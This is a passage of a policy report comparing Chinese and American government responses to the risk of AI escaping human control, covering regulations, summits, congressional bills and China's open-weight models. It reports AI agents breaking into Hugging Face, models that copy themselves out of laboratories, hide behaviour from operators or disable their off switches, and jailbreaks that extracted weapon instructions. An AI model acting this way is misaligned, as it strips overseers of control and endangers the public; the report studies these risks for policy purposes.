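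Alex Colville of China Media Project thinks the official words have little to do with what companies release. In late 2025 he and his colleagues tricked DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max into giving English-language instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. They used a simple method that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier and OpenAI had since blocked. It took them about five minutes, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that some models took its testers up to seven hours. He also found that, according to DeepSeek's own technical papers, its model was tricked up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

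A few successful tricks don't show how often a model fails, so DeepSeek's own figure is the better evidence. Colville's examples also concern people misusing an obedient model, and a model could refuse every such request and still escape its operators' control. But his comparison is hard to explain away, because the American company had fixed this weakness and the Chinese ones had not, even though China has detailed rules on AI and the United States has few. China's rules are detailed about politics, and the companies complied with them.

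Colville adds that when Beijing has demanded growth, local governments have often put it ahead of safety rules, as they did with environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s. Beijing now wants agents and smart devices throughout the economy by 2027. He cites the smart-bike company Hello, which announced plans for 70,000 self-driving vehicles. Soon afterwards, its test car ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had safety standards for such vehicles. Local governments could also neglect rules for agents, even if the central government is serious about them.

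### Models nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest test of Beijing's sincerity, because limiting them would mean giving up something China values. TC260 concedes that users can remove, weaken or bypass open models' safety mechanisms and that developers cannot fix every copy, so the monitoring and emergency response it recommends could not cover all of them.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that open models don't urgently need regulation yet but might soon, for example after a jump in ability. They found that China lacks adequate ways to assess such models and track where they spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre, which did not exist when they wrote, and three tiers of control, the strictest for models that would be seriously dangerous in malicious hands.

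Open models also have safety advantages. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Outsiders can also inspect an open model for back doors and deception without its maker's permission. These advantages are greatest while models are too weak to cause a disaster, and they shrink as models improve.

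Colville overstated the case in arguing that Xi's November 2025 promise to deepen open-source cooperation with the world made a reversal impossible. Z.AI's staged release shows that a company can delay publication without abandoning it. In October 2026 Beijing introduced new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. So far neither the government nor any large Chinese developer has refused to publish a model on the grounds that it might act outside human control.

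### What the measures cost

A government that feared losing control of AI would accept some loss of growth, prestige or speed to prevent it. The table compares the main measures by how much of such loss each involves. These estimates are judgements.

| Measure | Does it bind? | What it costs | How far it deals with loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TC260 frameworks | No | Very little | Directly, in growing detail |
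| CAICT's Benchmark 2.0 | No | Testing staff, with little embarrassment for companies | Directly, but with no published results |
| Ethics review of research | Yes | Paperwork and some delay | Only if reviewers ask about it |
| Planned agent standard | It would | Engineering work and slower products | Depends on the text |
| Emergency guidelines | No | Very little | Barely |
| Suspension power in an AI law | Not enacted | Investors' confidence | Directly |
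| Limits on open models | No general rule | Influence abroad and market share | Directly |

The measures that deal most directly with loss of control either demand little of AI companies or don't yet exist. The binding ones demand more, but officials had other reasons for adopting them. Beijing is willing to impose demanding rules on AI companies when it is convinced of a danger. It makes developers filter their training data and maintain thousands of test questions to keep chatbots politically safe, but it has not required comparable work to show that a model will obey a shutdown order.

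The concern may still be sincere. A government that believed loss of control was possible but years away would act much as Beijing has, writing guidance, funding tests, watching foreign incidents and waiting. CAICT recommended this approach in November 2025, when it could still call the danger unlikely in the near term. If the institute repeats its exercise after the incidents of 2026 and still ranks a chatbot that leaks information above a model that disables its own off switch, low likelihood will be a much weaker reason for that ranking.

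## Whether the appeal to state survival persuades Beijing more than Washington

If the appeal to state survival persuades Chinese leaders more than American ones, Americans can hardly cite China as their reason not to slow down. Politicians in both countries readily endorse human control of AI but seldom give anything up for it, so a fair comparison has to look at what they do as well as what they say.

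### A test of persuasion

A government has accepted the argument if it describes uncontrolled AI as a danger to its own rule, names its own country's systems as a possible source of that danger, and makes a sacrifice because of it, such as slower growth or a quarrel with a powerful company.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation. Officials who speak only of the danger to humanity may just be being diplomatic. Those who fear only foreign systems have a reason to build their own faster. Those who fear their own systems but give nothing up may be sincere, but not convinced enough to act.

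The standard is high, but governments can meet it. Beijing came close on another subject when it reined in Ant Group and accepted the effect on investors.

The argument needs slightly different wording for Washington, because American presidents and legislators expect to leave office and "the end of our rule" can't mean to them what it means to the Party. The nearest equivalent is that the American government, whoever held office, would lose control of its own weapons, money and infrastructure, which is how Tegmark put it when he opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A president with two years left has a smaller stake in this than a party that intends to govern indefinitely. That difference in motive is the best reason to expect the argument to persuade Beijing more, but it doesn't show what either audience has concluded.

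### The White House

Two days after Amodei proposed a slowdown, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for safety rules, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). *Trump dismisses AI warnings, says regulations will benefit China* (Boak, 2026) reports that he also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things.

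Ten days later, on the morning of Xi's visit to the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026).

The Department of Justice (DOJ) could charge the head of an AI company, but it could do very little about a system that had copied itself to servers around the world. Trump seems to see the danger as coming from reckless or disloyal people, much as Chen Yixin sees it as coming from hostile forces. Trump's reply to the warning that uncontrolled AI would threaten his own country is in effect that he is in charge, so nobody need worry. Chen's first remedy, the Party's overall leadership, is a more modest version of the same reply.

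It is harder to warn Trump that uncontrolled AI could threaten the state because he uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and American officials have started to do the same. If an adviser told him that a superintelligence might unseat the government, the adviser would, in Trump's terms, be talking about the technology he boasts of leading the world in.

Vice President JD Vance was suspicious for a different reason. He found it odd that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*). He questioned the companies' motives but did not say whether AI could escape control.

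Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main exception. On 21 September he announced that the two countries would hold a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", and said Washington had proposed a way for each to notify the other. Notification is useful only if American systems, as well as Chinese ones, might cause an incident the other side needs to hear about. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that in November he said the talks were also meant to keep human judgement in control and share ways of testing advanced models. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

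Bessent comes close to admitting that American AI could be dangerous. But he speaks only of common threats and does not say that the American government might lose power to AI, and he favours modest, voluntary guardrails.

Trump sounded milder by November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. In the same remarks he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that the extracts White House reporters circulated mentioned no new order, bill or rule.

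Trump has been willing to restrict AI companies for other reasons, as when Anthropic had to take its most advanced models offline in June 2026. His administration has asked for nothing comparable over loss of control, and the White House accord with AI companies of September 2026 is voluntary. Both Washington and Beijing restrict their companies over dangers they already feared, such as foreigners having American technology in Washington's case and forbidden speech in Beijing's.

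### Congress

Members of Congress have listened more closely than the White House. In June 2025 the House select committee on China held a hearing on how to stay ahead in AI. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. That September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to federal tests, including for loss of control.

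The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave legislators a real case to consider. On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, held a closed briefing at the Capitol. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack. Tegmark's inclusion gave senators as good a chance as any Chinese official has had to hear the argument that uncontrolled AI would threaten their own state.

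Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would "get out of control unless we do something". He thought Congress had about a year to act, and called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl" (NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026)). The organisers meant the event to be bipartisan, but HuffPost Greece, citing NBC News, reported that one Republican senator attended. It also reported that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, objected to mechanisms for shutting AI down.

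Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said people are now like managers with AI employees. After automation they would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on the AIs to tell them what was happening (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

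Kokotajlo was describing companies, but a ministry or an army that bought such systems would be in the same position. In the danger he describes, leaders keep their titles but lose the ability to check what they are signing. Politicians in either capital would probably accept this idea more easily than that of a machine overthrowing the government, because they already know what it is like to depend on briefings.

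Legislators have drafted bills to match. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill that would ban superintelligence, suspend advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. After the head of AI at Meta warned in November of losing control, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban before 2027, and Sanders asked "the new Democratic majority" to enact both (Common Dreams).

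All of these politicians name American systems as the source of the danger. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports in Turkish that Lieu called the Hugging Face attack a science-fiction scenario that had happened, and said that people must control AI and not the reverse. But apart from Tokuda's question, the politicians mostly present the danger as one to people or to humanity. Few say that the United States government might stop governing.

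Congress as a whole has also made no sacrifice. NDTV Profit described AI regulation in the Senate as stalled. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that rushed rules would lose the race to China (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Sponsors risk little by proposing a bill they know will fail, so the proposals by Sanders and Ansari are weaker evidence than their content suggests. They will become better evidence if their sponsors press them with a majority behind them, against a president who can veto the result.

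### People who made the case in China

Musk's account of his 2023 meetings is still the only first-hand report of someone telling Chinese officials that AI might replace the Party. Other visitors have since used different arguments for taking loss of control seriously.

Beall was one of them. In April 2026 he spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and Karson Elmgren, a co-author of the study of CnAISDA. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the staff of the National Security Council. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how they divided the work. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained technical methods, including layers of monitoring, research into what happens inside a model, and the use of AI to oversee AI. Kelly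 presented a method that intelligence agencies use to spot early signs of a crisis, adapted to AI that is escaping control.

They spoke at a forum at Fudan University and another in Beijing, and met researchers, officials and industry representatives in private. In summary, they argued that AI poses risks neither country can manage alone. They say they listened carefully and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. But they name no Chinese counterpart and report no reply, so a reader can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. They were also writing about two days before a summit at which they wanted the two presidents to discuss AI, which gave them a reason not to report a poor reception.

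Three people with long experience of national security and China say they appealed to shared risk, though they could have appealed to the Party's survival. One likely reason is that an American who tells a Chinese official that his government might fall sounds as if he is threatening it. Chinese leaders have suspected Washington of wanting to overthrow the Party for as long as it has ruled. The self-threat argument is therefore harder to make in Beijing than in Washington, where many people openly predict the government's collapse.

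Chinese participants in such talks give a similar picture. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, an essay from Tsinghua CISS, says that expert discussions between the two countries cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and the meaning of terms. It also reports, from personal observation, that many experts on both sides share similar concerns whatever their politics. This is good evidence about experts but weak evidence about the officials they advise, and people who attend these meetings year after year are the ones most likely to agree.

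The argument also reaches the Chinese public. In January 2026, the day after Amodei published an essay on the risks of advanced AI, the influential WeChat account AI Era gave its readers a faithful and earnest summary. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) takes this as a sign that Western safety writing is surprisingly well received in Chinese technology media. A sceptical forum essay, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, argues that Chinese scientists have learned to say the right words to get their papers published, and that Chinese AI safety forums consist mostly of expatriates or people outside the country who repeat Western ideas. Both may be right about the people they describe, since a widely read technology blog and a small forum for enthusiasts have little in common.

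The closest thing to a report of official Chinese doubt comes from an unnamed US official. When Xi said at the White House that the two countries must ensure AI is "always under human control", the official told the Los Angeles Times that this reflected growing concern in China over whether either government could contain the technology. If that is accurate, some people in Beijing doubt their own state's ability to stay in control, which is very close to the argument that uncontrolled AI would threaten China itself. But this is one official's impression of what another government thinks. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's own readout of that day's talks referred to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and a government can worry about misuse without doubting its own ability to control the technology.

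### The two capitals side by side

The table applies the test to public statements and actions up to November 2026. Its judgements are interpretations, and the one about China's leaders would change most if their private discussions became known.

| Audience | Danger to its own rule | Its own systems as a source | Cost accepted over loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | No. Trump presents his rule as the safeguard | By implication, in Bessent's notification proposal | None beyond voluntary steps |
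| Congress | Rarely. Most speak of humanity | Yes, openly | Large costs proposed, none enacted |
| China's top leaders | Not in public | Only through general wording | Very little |
| Chinese regulators | No | Partly, in technical guidance on AI in general | Some paperwork and delay for research |

None of these audiences is fully persuaded. Xi has gone much further than Trump in what he says about human control, while members of Congress have gone much further than Xi in saying whose laboratories are dangerous. Comparing only the two presidents would suggest that Beijing was easier to persuade, but China's legislature has held nothing like the Hawley hearing.

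The fact that Xi has shown more concern about AI than Trump is also poor evidence that the appeal to survival worked on him. His calls for controllable AI go back to 2018, years before Musk's meetings, so he may have been more concerned to begin with. Showing that the appeal works better in Beijing would require evidence that Chinese officials changed their positions more than American ones after hearing it, and nobody has produced any.

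The appeal may fail in both Washington and Beijing if leaders there don't believe in superintelligence. An opinion article in The Western Journal argued in May 2026 that neither the White House nor the Politburo really does. This fits Trump, who uses the word for any AI. It has fit Beijing less well since November, when *Qiushi*, a Party journal, warned of an intelligence explosion. But one article doesn't show that the Politburo expects an intelligence explosion soon, and an official who doesn't expect one has no reason to fear for his government, however much he values power.

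Few people have tried the appeal on Washington, either. Those who want Trump to make a deal with China usually argue for it on other grounds. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) urged him to prevent a race to dangerous superintelligence as the crowning achievement of a peacemaker. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued before the September summit that loss of control could endanger Americans, Chinese and people everywhere. Neither argument rests on the survival of the American government, so Trump's refusal is weak evidence of how he would respond to one that did.

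### What else could explain the difference

Censorship distorts the comparison with Washington in both directions. Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that public debate about AI is quiet in China because of control, not because people consent. A Chinese official who feared for the Party could hardly say so, and a Chinese engineer who thought the subject was nonsense might not contradict Xi's speech. Americans regularly say both things in public. It is therefore unfair to judge Beijing by whether it publicly admits that AI could end Party rule. Burdens on companies are a much fairer measure, because a company would notice a compulsory safety test even if no newspaper explained the reason.

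China's position in the race is harder to discount as a motive for its warnings. A country that is behind gains when the leader slows down, so its leaders can praise caution with little sacrifice. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from about 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three. If Beijing warned of loss of control only to hold back a stronger rival, its warnings should have weakened as it caught up, but they grew stronger. That is some evidence that the warnings were sincere, though the models also became more dangerous over the same period, which would have alarmed even leaders whose earlier warnings were strategic. Chinese officials also turned down Amodei's proposed slowdown, chiefly because it came with chip controls, whereas a government that merely wanted the Americans to stop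 might have bargained over the terms.

The AI industry spent years persuading politicians in Washington to see AI as a contest with China. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how Wang and other executives had promoted the idea of a contest, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance. An official who believes this will consider it a distraction to warn that uncontrolled AI threatens the United States itself. Chinese companies also lobby, but more quietly, and they don't run advertisements addressed to the general secretary.

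Wang, now Meta's head of AI, wrote the November warning that Ansari and Sanders reacted to. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to make him do so, according to Common Dreams. By the standard this report applies to governments, Wang has been persuaded that AI, including his own company's, is dangerous, but has not yet accepted a sacrifice. His industry remains divided. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Musk, Mark Zuckerberg preferred market-led safeguards, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new regulation (Mint's *Trump's no ‘guardrails’ to Xi ‘human control’*).

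Who delivers the warning matters at least as much as what it says. Amodei's essay reached both capitals in the same week. Trump said a slowdown would please only China, while Chinese state media called it a plan to keep China down. These claims contradict each other, and neither addresses whether the systems can be controlled. Each government seems to have judged the essay by its author, an American executive whom Trump dislikes and who wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Attendance at Sanders's briefing suggests that he has the same difficulty with Republican senators. For a fair comparison, each government would have to hear the argument from someone it trusts. In Beijing that might be a scientist such as Andrew Yao, and in Washington a retired general or a Republican donor.

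Some Western advocates add that Chinese leaders respond better to engineering arguments than to appeals to emotion. If so, a foreigner's bad experience with talk of extinction might reflect his style more than his message. An engineer could present the argument that uncontrolled AI threatens China itself without drama, as a list of the points where a ministry's AI agents could act without an official being able to check or stop them.

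The 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in an American laboratory, and American newspapers covered it for weeks. Congress became much more interested in the subject afterwards, so its willingness to blame American systems may owe more to the attack than to any argument. Chinese officials read about the same events as news of a foreign failure. They might react much as Congress did if a Chinese laboratory caused a breach on that scale, but the loophole that Moonshot's model exploited in a test was too small and technical to show whether they would.

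Elections also make American motives harder to judge. Boak reports that AI had become a political liability before the November midterms, because many voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education. A representative who votes to restrain AI may be responding to those voters. Chinese officials face no such election, so voter pressure would not be a competing explanation if Beijing imposed a burdensome rule on its laboratories.

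### Evidence that would settle it

An experiment would need to measure how much the appeal to survival changes officials' views, rather than which country's officials are more worried, because the two groups start with different views. Researchers could randomly assign officials in each country to read a short briefing saying either that uncontrolled AI endangers humanity or that it would first endanger their own government. They would then ask all the officials whether they would support compulsory tests before large training runs, even if the tests delayed their own country's laboratories by six months.

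Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of Chinese officials support a cautious AI policy after reading that AI threatens humanity, and 75 per cent after reading that it threatens their government. For American officials, the figures are 30 and 45 per cent. The Chinese officials would be much more cautious overall, but the appeal to state survival would be more persuasive in Washington, because it raises support by 15 percentage points among the Americans and only 5 among the Chinese. Comparing these increases also removes much of the effect of politeness, since a Chinese official who approves of anything that sounds responsible would do so whichever warning they read.

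Polls of the general public can't replace a survey of officials, because ordinary citizens don't run the state whose survival is at issue, and in China they have little say in what it does. IST has a project, supported by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, that will study, among other things, how much AI risk policymakers would accept in return for the benefits. That is the right population, but measuring how much risk they accept won't show which argument changes it. Political scientists have run survey experiments on provincial and city leaders in China on other subjects, so getting permission is a bigger obstacle in Beijing than finding a method. Officials who feared that their answers would reach their superiors might also give the safe reply whichever argument they were shown.

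Evidence that is easier to get would help in the meantime. Another participant in one of Musk's 2023 meetings could confirm or correct his account. Kelly and his colleagues could publish how their Chinese counterparts replied, without naming them. A transcript of Sanders's briefing would show whether Tegmark made the survival argument there and whether any senator took it up.

The notification channel that Bessent proposed could turn out to be the most useful test, because both governments would face the same difficulty in using it. To warn the other that an AI system from its own country had slipped out of its operators' control, either one would have to accept the embarrassment of being the source. If Beijing and Washington used the channel only to complain about each other's hackers, that would suggest each still thinks of uncontrolled AI as something that happens to its rival.

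## What Beijing does about the danger: restraint, tighter control or a faster race

If China's leaders came to believe that a Chinese AI system could escape its operators and endanger the state, they could hold back development, alone or by agreement with the United States. They could put laboratories under closer Party supervision and let the work continue. Or they could speed up, believing that the country with the best AI is the safest. Beijing already does some of each, so the question is which response grows when officials become more worried.

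### The chatbot delay of 2023

China came closest to holding AI back in 2023. In March, Baidu showed Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, only to invited users. In April, the CAC published draft rules requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering such services to the public. Companies then delayed their launches for months while the regulator finished the rules, according to CNA. The rules took effect in August, and Baidu and several others opened their chatbots to the public at the end of that month.

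This is a good precedent for Tegmark's argument, because a government worried about its hold on opinion made some of its best-known companies wait. But the wait applied only to public launches, and laboratories went on training models. Regulators feared what chatbots would say, which companies could largely fix in a few months with filters and test questions. Nobody has a comparable fix for a model that hides its behaviour, so a delay for that reason would have no obvious end. Chinese companies also lost little ground to foreign rivals by waiting, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and the censors blocked it.

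### Talks with the United States

An agreement with Washington would address the main objection to China holding back alone, that the United States would get ahead. Xi and Biden agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said its delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing the technology. Neither side announced an agreement.

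Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their readouts. Beijing gave up little by agreeing. The party insists on commanding the army and has no wish to hand its most powerful weapons to a machine, so in this case restraint also served the state's survival. The statement provided for no inspections, and neither country had to slow its AI laboratories.

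Under Trump the official AI talks lapsed. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but AI Safety in China notes that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) welcomed the summit for bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American and other specialists were unsure how much the new channels would accomplish.

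The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit also shows why American accounts should be checked against Chinese ones. It repeated Beijing's new phrase for US-China relations, "strategic stability". But Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found that it claimed the two countries agreed on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons, which Chinese statements did not confirm.

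After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Bessent had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That description might not cover a model that had copied itself out of a laboratory but had not yet damaged anything, although this would be the most useful kind of incident to hear about early.

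Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They described the wider conversation differently. In Xinhua's readout, Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths and stop guarding against each other, which is a complaint about chip controls. He also asked both countries to prevent the misuse of AI together and to keep the technology under human *guankong* (管控, "management and control"), a term officials also use for traffic and borders.

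Xinhua's account of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, comes closer to describing a loss of control. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always" remains under human control, and the account does not mention misuse. He had said something similar at the White House in September, so the change may be only in what the drafters chose to record.

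Trump claimed much more for the Shenzhen meeting. According to a Hong Kong report by 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. The next day, when he announced the "joint guardrails", he told reporters that the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he did not specify what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

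Bessent gave the most specific account of the promise on military decisions, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's readout mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In it, Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, while Xi uses the term "artificial intelligence". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, written just after the meeting, noted that the White House had not yet released its own readout.

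| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Common ground on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse, including by China | Protested against restrictions, backed the UN | None announced |
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the use of nuclear weapons | The same | A specific promise, without inspections |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mainly trade and "strategic stability" | "Strategic stability" | Talks to follow |
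| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | AI dialogue, an incident channel, preventing misuse, human control | The dialogue and the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and people in military decisions | Communication on safety risks, human control | A general wish to manage the risks |

The presidents could have issued a written statement on AI in Shenzhen. On the same day, China, Russia and the United States jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But governments have had decades to agree on that wording, and nobody has yet worked out an equivalent for AI, so the lack of a written statement need not mean bad faith.

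The competition continued despite the talks. Three days before the two men met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump said afterwards, "Whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that a lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its advantage. That is a fair description, and it explains why Chinese officials would accept a telephone line but not a limit on the pace of AI development.

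They may also doubt that Trump can keep his promises. His party lost both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that he now has less room to do so.

### Monitors at home, the United Nations abroad

The first step in Amodei's September plan was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. CNA reports that Beijing has proposed nothing similar. China's system relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

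Officials have not explained this at length, but the likely reasons are secrecy and distrust. To judge whether a model was dangerous, a monitor would need close access to the model, its training data and the computers that ran it. The MSS would regard a foreigner with that access as a spy, or at least as someone a spy would want to recruit. A company might not want to reveal which chips it used. A Chinese monitor's approval would not reassure anyone in Washington, because no institution in China is independent of the Party.

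China does let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit some of its civilian nuclear sites. But those inspectors can measure nuclear material without taking any away, whereas an evaluator with full access to an AI model could steal it. Monitors would be much easier to accept if engineers could check a training run without seeing the model itself, which is partly why the scientists at the Venice meeting asked for research on verification.

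Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of international AI governance. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the Security Council in September 2025 that major powers should prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and keep AI under human control at all times. The next day he supported two new UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel, and said the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed would complement them. AI Safety in China found few details on how the organisation would work.

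A UN process lets China help write the rules. China holds a veto in the Security Council and has more friends at the UN than in any group that Washington convenes. It is also gaining more, and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same Security Council meeting that his government would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. A year later, after the September summit, he warned against "a globalist scheme of control". China can therefore support worldwide rules with little risk of having to obey them soon. Beijing may well be sincere, but its support for the UN is weak evidence that it is willing to hold back, because none of the bodies it backs can inspect a laboratory or stop its work.

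### Tighter Party control

Chen Yixin's first remedy was Party leadership. The reasoning is sound but limited. People build AI, cut corners, hide accidents and connect untested systems to power grids, and a Party that can dismiss or jail them can prevent much of this recklessness. It has officials and Party committees inside major companies, and it registers chatbots before the public can use them. On 23 September, the day before Xi's White House talks, the business site Yicai reported that two more generative AI services had completed registration in Shanghai.

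Supervision would be most useful if Beijing wanted a halt, since its order would reach every laboratory. Beijing would also need accurate information from local governments, and those that put growth first may not supply it. In the 2010s, some local governments under-reported air pollution until Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams.

The inspectors would then need to know what to look for. TC260's 2025 emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into four grades, and AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the worst grade. The guidelines cover forbidden content, data and cyberattacks. The responses include suspending the service and retraining the model, which are possible only if the operators still control the system.

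Even a loyal manager can't report what a model hides from him, so a system that evades its operators would also evade the officials above them. Harsh punishment could make this worse, because an engineer who expects to lose his job over an accident has a reason not to mention strange behaviour until he is sure something is wrong.

Some proposals for tighter control would also give AI more autonomy. In *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, the computer scientist Han Honggui argued that slow, manual defences can't keep up with AI-driven cyberattacks. He recommended defensive systems that learn continuously and adapt on their own. He may be right about the attacks, but his advice would put software that changes itself in charge of guarding the state's networks, where a loss of control would do the most harm.

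### A faster race

In an interview in autumn 2025, Li Yan, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, named two global dangers, people losing control of self-learning AI and great powers misjudging each other. As AI Safety in China summarises it, she said China's answer consisted of technological self-reliance, economic openness, global cooperation and the supervision of risks. Although she takes loss of control seriously, her list did not include slower development.

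American policy strengthens the case for self-reliance. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further curbs to push Chinese companies towards building everything themselves. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought it was probably many years behind in that effort. Turning down usable chips is meant to make it harder for foreigners to slow China down later, though it could look like restraint because it slows Chinese laboratories for now.

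Some of these laboratories also say they want AI that improves itself. The Chinese press reported that Tang Jie, in a January 2026 letter to Zhipu's staff, named continual learning and "autonomous evolution" (自主进化) among the company's research directions. Xiao Qian cited him, among other developers, as favouring responsible deployment. At the Beijing developers' meeting that month, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that a gradual form of self-learning had already begun. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that Claude had written 95 per cent of the code for one of Anthropic's own products.

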